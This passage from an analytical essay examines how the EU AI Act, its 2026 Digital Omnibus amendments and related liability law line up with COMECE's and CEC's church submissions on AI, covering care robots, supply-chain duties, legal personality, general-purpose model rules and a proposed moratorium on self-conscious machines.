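Companies also want a narrow high-risk category, since every system in it costs money to document and monitor. The 2026 law partly met this demand by specifying that AI used solely for convenience, user assistance or performance, with no bearing on safety, is not a safety component. A system whose failure would endanger people still counts as a safety component.

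### A robot in a nursing home

A nursing home might buy a robot to lift residents out of bed, monitor their health and keep them company. The rules that apply to the robot depend on what its maker intends it to do.

The robot is high-risk through Annex I if its maker sells it as a medical device, for instance to monitor a heart condition, and medical device law requires a notified body. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) cover this route. The notified body would check the robot against the requirements of both the AI Act and medical device law, so COMECE would get the independent assessment it wants.

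If the robot is only a lifting machine, the Act's high-risk requirements no longer apply to it directly, because the Digital Omnibus moved machinery to Section B of Annex I in 2026. The Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into the machinery rules, and these should apply by 2 August 2028. Machinery law will then determine whether the maker needs an outside check.

A robot that only chats with residents would probably not be high-risk, because Annex III does not list companionship and the robot's voice is not a safety component. COMECE warned about this gap. If the same robot inferred residents' emotions from their faces or voices, it would normally be high-risk, since Annex III includes emotion recognition under biometrics, and its maker might need a notified body to assess it.

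COMECE wanted residents to have the power to end a robot's use. Even high-risk status would not give them that power, because Article 14 requires a way to stop a high-risk system but gives that control to the staff who oversee it.

### Responsibility along the supply chain

A nursing-home robot might use one company's language model and another's cameras, and carry a third's brand name. COMECE and CEC made a request about such supply chains in January 2022, which also mentioned conflicts with privacy and policing law. They did not suggest how to divide responsibility among the companies.

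Article 25 of the Act gives the provider's duties to anyone who puts their own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies it, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A hospital that used a general chatbot to rank emergency patients would become a provider. The original provider must help the new one, unless it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses. Component suppliers must also agree in writing to share what the provider needs, with an exception for most free and open-source tools.

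The 2021 proposal did not include the duties to help a new provider and to make written agreements with suppliers, so the law moved towards the churches' request. That request was so general, though, that many different rules would have met it. In 2026 the European Parliament and Council made the duty to help more precise. The original provider must, where relevant, supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system can fail, and give access for testing. A company that breaches these duties now risks a fine. The 2026 law also lets the Commission limit some of the AI Act's requirements where product legislation already gives equal protection. This should reduce overlap, but it does little about the churches' examples of privacy and policing.

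### The delay to 2027 and 2028

Few of these high-risk rules apply yet. Providers were supposed to comply from 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for products in Annex I. The Digital Omnibus moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The legislators justified the delay by saying that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and that companies would otherwise face much higher costs.

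For some systems, the delay will last longer than those dates suggest. If at least one unit of a model is sold before the rules start, the model is exempt until its design changes significantly, and the maker can keep selling new units. A care robot launched in early 2028 as a medical device could stay on sale for years without meeting the new requirements, although medical device law would still apply. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed significantly.

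COMECE is not known to have commented on the postponement.

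## Human-centric AI, general-purpose models and the statement of January 2024

COMECE and the EU both call their approach to AI "human-centric". For the EU, this mostly means that AI should be safe, respect people's rights and stay under human control. COMECE wants this too, but it draws legal conclusions from a religious account of what a person is.

### The person and the machine

In its 2020 submission, COMECE described the human person as "qualitatively different from other beings" and as intelligent, free and therefore capable of moral acts. AI systems are not free in this sense, so COMECE thought it wrong to judge what they do by the moral criteria that apply to people. It added that human life is communal as well as personal, and that AI must serve the common good. In Catholic teaching, the common good is roughly the social conditions that allow everyone to flourish.

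COMECE's *Robotisation of Life* (2019) contains the fullest version of the argument. A machine can start processes, interact with people and do harm, but it acts on human programming, while a person can question the criteria by which they decide. COMECE concluded that a robot is "not properly a moral agent" and that humans always bear the ultimate responsibility. The paper also explains why COMECE considers individual rights insufficient. Robots could take over the simple jobs in which young and unskilled people start work, which could deepen inequality even if no employer violated anyone's rights.

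The point about programming is now outdated, since developers train modern language models on data and often cannot predict what they will do. The conclusion about responsibility still holds, because a company still chooses whether to sell an unpredictable system.

### Legal personality and the word "autonomy"

COMECE first applied this view to EU law in 2017. The European Parliament had asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. COMECE replied that legal responsibility requires a capacity for freedom, and that "freedom is more than autonomy". For example, a hospital robot may navigate a ward without help, but it cannot decide that it ought to do something else.

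Companies, like robots, have no free will, but they are legal persons. COMECE explained the difference in 2019 by saying that a company is a legal fiction with human beings behind it. This doesn't quite settle the matter, because a robot also has human beings behind it, and Parliament was looking for a way to compensate victims, not to raise the status of machines. COMECE made a stronger argument when it pointed out that victims could already use the law on defective products and on damage caused by things in someone's care. An electronic person with no money of its own might mainly protect the company that built it.

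By 2020 the Commission had dropped the idea, a decision COMECE "warmly" welcomed. COMECE also argued against separate liability rules for different levels of autonomy, because it thought the levels would be hard to tell apart. As part of that argument, it advised against using the words "autonomy" and "behaviour" for AI, since it considered these concepts typical of a human person. However, COMECE's own 2019 paper refers to the autonomy of robots, sometimes in quotation marks and sometimes not.

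The AI Act's central definition, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*, describes an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". Recital 12 in the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) explains autonomy here as some independence from human involvement, which does not imply free will. But recital 29 uses the same word for what manipulative AI takes away from people, so the Act does mix the two senses in the way COMECE feared. This has little practical effect, because the Act gives no AI system legal personality and places its duties on people, companies and public bodies.

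The definition departs more seriously from COMECE's view on who sets a system's goals. COMECE agreed with the White Paper that humans "determine and program the goals" of AI, and the 2021 proposal likewise referred to "human-defined objectives". The final text refers instead to "explicit or implicit objectives", which under recital 12 may differ from the system's intended purpose. The recital also excludes software that merely executes rules written by people, so the robot COMECE described in 2019, which could "only follow the procedures for which it has been programmed", would be unlikely to count as AI under the Act.

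### Whether the ethical standards became stronger

In the summer of 2021, COMECE and CEC welcomed the human-centric approach of the Commission's proposal but found its references to ethical standards "decidedly weak". They asked the Slovenian Presidency for changes to strengthen both the approach and the references. They did not name a missing standard or suggest where one should be added.

Article 1 of the final Act, which Springlex's *Artificial intelligence act* (2024) reproduces, puts the internal market first. The Act's purpose is to improve how that market works and to promote "human-centric and trustworthy" AI, while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights and supporting innovation. Recital 6, under which AI should be a tool for people, "with the ultimate aim of increasing human well-being", comes closer to COMECE's language, but neither passage mentions the common good.

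The main ethical addition is recital 27, which refers to guidelines that an expert group wrote for the Commission in 2019. Under their seven principles, AI systems should stay under human control, be robust, protect personal data, be transparent, treat people fairly, and benefit society and the environment, and someone should be accountable for them.

The 2021 proposal had no such list. But the recital calls the principles "non-binding", and a preamble cannot create duties on its own. Parliament's position of June 2023 would have put similar principles into an article and required everyone covered by the Act to make their best efforts to follow them. The negotiators moved them to the preamble.

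The principles are meant to take effect mainly through codes of conduct. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 95 Codes of Conduct for Voluntary Application of Specific Requirements*, the EU's AI Office and the member states must encourage codes under which companies apply some or all of the high-risk requirements to other AI systems. The codes can also cover the EU's ethics guidelines. The 2021 proposal provided for voluntary codes but did not mention the guidelines. Providers "should be encouraged" to write codes, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 165*, but companies are not legally required to follow them.

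The references to ethics therefore became longer and more precise, but hardly more binding. Taken literally, the churches got most of what they asked for, since their complaint was about the references. One could also argue that they focused on the wrong part of the Act. *The European Union’s AI Act*, a scholarly chapter, describes a "legal turn" in which the EU stopped relying on non-binding ethics codes and passed a law. On this view, the binding rules on data quality and human oversight are the ethical standards.

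Those rules still contain little about communities. The Conference of European Churches (CEC) had noticed the same gap in a draft of the 2019 guidelines. Its *Comments on Draft Ethics Guidelines on AI* (2019) asked for an ethics that "decentralizes the individual human" and takes community life, the common good and ecology seriously. COMECE did not sign the comments and would probably have worded this request differently, given how often it insists on the primacy of the person. The principle of societal and environmental well-being in recital 27 partly meets the request.

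### "A European Call for Responsibility"

In its statement of 27 January 2024, COMECE welcomed the negotiators' deal as "a genuine attempt" to put people first in the digital future. It then set out eleven points for applying the law and developing it further. (It attributed the deal to Parliament and "the European Council", which is the body of national leaders and not the one that legislates.)

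In some of the points, COMECE asked for things the Act already required of high-risk systems, such as risk management and technical documentation. Other points would be hard to write into any law. COMECE wanted a "deeper anthropological understanding" of human freedom, self-consciousness and accountability, as distinct from the activities of "intelligent machines". It also wrote that AI is not only about economic growth and the protection of citizens' rights, which repeats its older argument that rights alone are too narrow a standard.

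The most interesting point for a legislator is COMECE's view that people should not anthropomorphise AI. COMECE may have been referring to how people talk about machines, as it was in 2020, or to how companies design them. Beyond its transparency rules for chatbots, the Act does little about either. It has no general rule against designing a chatbot to have a human name, speak in a warm voice and tell users it missed them.

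### The liability law the EU abandoned

The statement also names and supports one other piece of legislation, the AI Liability Directive, which the Commission had proposed in September 2022. Someone who sues over harm caused by AI normally has to prove that the defendant was at fault and that the fault caused the harm. Causation can be very hard to prove when the evidence is inside a company's software. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, the proposal would have let courts presume the causal link in some cases, unless the defendant disproved it, and order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. COMECE's support was consistent with its 2020 suggestion to reverse the burden of proof "in certain specific cases".

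The Commission announced in its 2025 work programme that it would withdraw the proposed directive because it did not expect an agreement. Kroet (2025) reported in *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals* that a spokesperson had confirmed the decision that July. The withdrawal became official in October. Parliament was also divided, and its internal market committee had called the law premature and unnecessary.

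The revised Product Liability Directive did meet another of COMECE's 2020 requests, by explicitly including software in the definition of a product. Reed Smith's *The EU legislative machine pulls back from ePrivacy Reg*, a law firm's commentary, argues that this directive and ordinary civil law should be enough. That may well be right for a nursing-home resident dropped by a faulty robot. But the directive compensates for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for discrimination, so a job applicant unfairly rejected by an algorithm has to rely on other laws, without the help that the abandoned proposal might have given.

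COMECE also asked in the statement whether copyright should protect "a purely artificial intelligence system". It did not answer directly, but repeated its 2019 argument against legal personality for robots. That argument is a good reason for a machine not to own a copyright, but it does not settle whether a human or a company should be able to own the copyright in a song that a machine composed.

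### A moratorium on self-conscious machines

Near the end of the statement, COMECE wrote that the rapid development of generative AI and large language models, along with continued research into self-conscious AI, had turned "a speculative notion into a tangible possibility" and drawn attention to existential risks. It called for a wider debate, including "the discussion of an international moratorium" on some research that develops self-conscious machines.

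COMECE asked for a discussion of a moratorium, but did not define self-consciousness or say which research it meant. The passage fits awkwardly with the rest of the statement, where self-consciousness is one of the things that set people apart from machines. In 2019 COMECE had limited its claims about robots to their "present phase of development", which left open whether later robots might be different. The Commission on Ethics may have thought a conscious machine unlikely but serious enough to need a debate, or its members may have disagreed with each other.

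The link between machine consciousness and existential risk is also missing. An AI system could escape its developers' control, or help someone make a biological weapon, without being conscious, and a conscious machine might be harmless. A moratorium of this kind would therefore leave out much of what people usually mean by existential risk from AI. A different argument for the moratorium is that a conscious machine might be able to suffer. COMECE did not make that argument, which would be hard to reconcile with its earlier insistence, in a contribution on digital ethics, that robots "should always remain objects under the responsibility of human persons".

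The AI Act could not have imposed such a moratorium in any case. According to Recital 25, the law excludes systems developed and used solely for scientific research, and mostly does not regulate research until a product reaches the market.

### What the press release changed

Most readers probably saw only the press release of 2 February, which is more enthusiastic than the statement. COMECE said in the statement that the EU was "attempting" to respond to AI with a framework that does justice to its ethical foundations, but in the press release it quoted Bishop Jamnik as saying that the Act "does justice" to them, and put a similar line in the headline. The reference to the Act's "recent adoption" also presented a provisional deal as a finished law.

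The press release leaves out generative AI, existential risks and the bishops' wish to discuss a moratorium on some research. It adds support for Pope Francis's call for "an international legally binding treaty on AI". The Pope made this call in his message for the World Day of Peace, which the statement quotes at length on other points. COMECE did not connect the treaty to the moratorium, although a treaty would be the natural way to impose one internationally.

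### General-purpose models

The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by their intended use. That works for software that only marks exams, but a large language model has many uses, including marking exams, writing advertisements and giving medical advice. In June 2023 Parliament added duties for the companies that build such models. France, Germany and Italy resisted these duties that autumn, and the issue became one of the last big disputes of the trilogue.

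Industry groups sided with the governments that wanted lighter rules. In DIGITALEUROPE's *Let's give AI in Europe a fighting chance* (2023), some 30 industry representatives backed limiting the rules for general-purpose models to transparency. They argued that the law should regulate risky uses, not a technology, and that nobody could measure whether a model was "high-impact". They also cited a cost of well over €300,000 for a company of 50 people to bring one AI product to market under the Act. The main counterargument was that a small company building on someone else's model cannot inspect the model's training data or repair its faults, so if only users of the model have duties, they may be unable to fulfil them.

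The final Act sets two levels of duties for general-purpose models. Article 53 applies to all such models and requires their providers to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose a systemic risk. Article 54 also requires most providers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it.

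Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk". They must test the models, including by trying to make them misbehave; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the models against theft and attack. A model is classified this way if it has "high impact capabilities". Under Article 51, the law presumes that it does if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Developers commonly estimate this number by multiplying six by the number of parameters (adjustable numbers in the model) and by the number of tokens (fragments of text) used in training. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens comes to 9 × 10²⁴, just below the threshold.

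Training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, but a company can calculate it before the model is tested. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes the threshold as a way to capture the most advanced models, which then came from a handful of companies. Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission when a model meets the threshold. The provider can try to show that the model poses no systemic risk despite meeting the threshold, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. It may change the threshold as methods improve, but the consolidated text of July 2026 still sets it at 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

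COMECE took no position on any of this. Its 2024 statement mentions large language models once, in the sentence about existential risks, and proposes no rule for the companies that build them. No other known COMECE text from these years proposes one either. The papers of 2020 to early 2022 came before ChatGPT, but the omission is more surprising in January 2024, weeks after governments had argued mainly about such rules in AI policy. The statement quotes a warning by Pope Francis that AI could help producers to "evade their obligation to act for the benefit of the community", which would have been an obvious argument for placing duties on model providers.

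### COMECE's view in 2026

By June 2026, COMECE's tone had become more critical. Agius's *Address to the European Parliament* (2026), given at the Article 17 seminar there, called the AI Act and the EU's other digital laws "necessary but not sufficient". It relied heavily on *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI. The Pope had signed the encyclical on 15 May and presented it ten days later, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026).

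Agius complained that the Act does not adequately address systems "designed to exploit loneliness or dependency". The concern has shifted slightly since 2020, when COMECE feared that a care robot might deceive a patient. Agius quoted the Pope's warning that the greater danger is a gradual loss of the desire for human relationships. This can happen even to someone who knows that the companion is a machine, so a notice that says "this is an AI" does not help them.

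He is probably right about the Act, though not completely. The ban on exploiting vulnerable people might not protect a lonely but healthy adult with a good salary, because recital 29's examples of social and economic vulnerability are extreme poverty and membership of a minority. But the recital also covers harm that builds up over time, which would help a case against a companion app.

Agius also made more specific demands than COMECE had in 2024. He wanted independent ethical audits involving civil society, and a binding duty on service providers to design their services to suit children's ages. He also wanted explainability, bias audits and incident reporting to be "legally enforceable, not merely aspirational". Article 55 already makes incident reporting compulsory for the largest models, but Agius did not specifically mention general-purpose models.

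European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that "what the Pope describes is what Europe is already doing", and pointed to the bans on social scoring and on systems that exploit the most vulnerable (Camara, 2026, *Pope Leo’s AI vision mirrors Europe’s own rules*).

COMECE's other 2026 papers are milder. Its April contribution to the Cypriot Presidency did not mention AI or the AI Act, and asked only that technological innovation respect the precautionary principle. CEC and COMECE's *Irish Presidency of the Council of the European Union* (2026) welcomed the Act as the first binding law of its kind and insisted on "the primacy of the human being in all ethical questions". It did not repeat Agius's criticism or make any proposal on general-purpose models.
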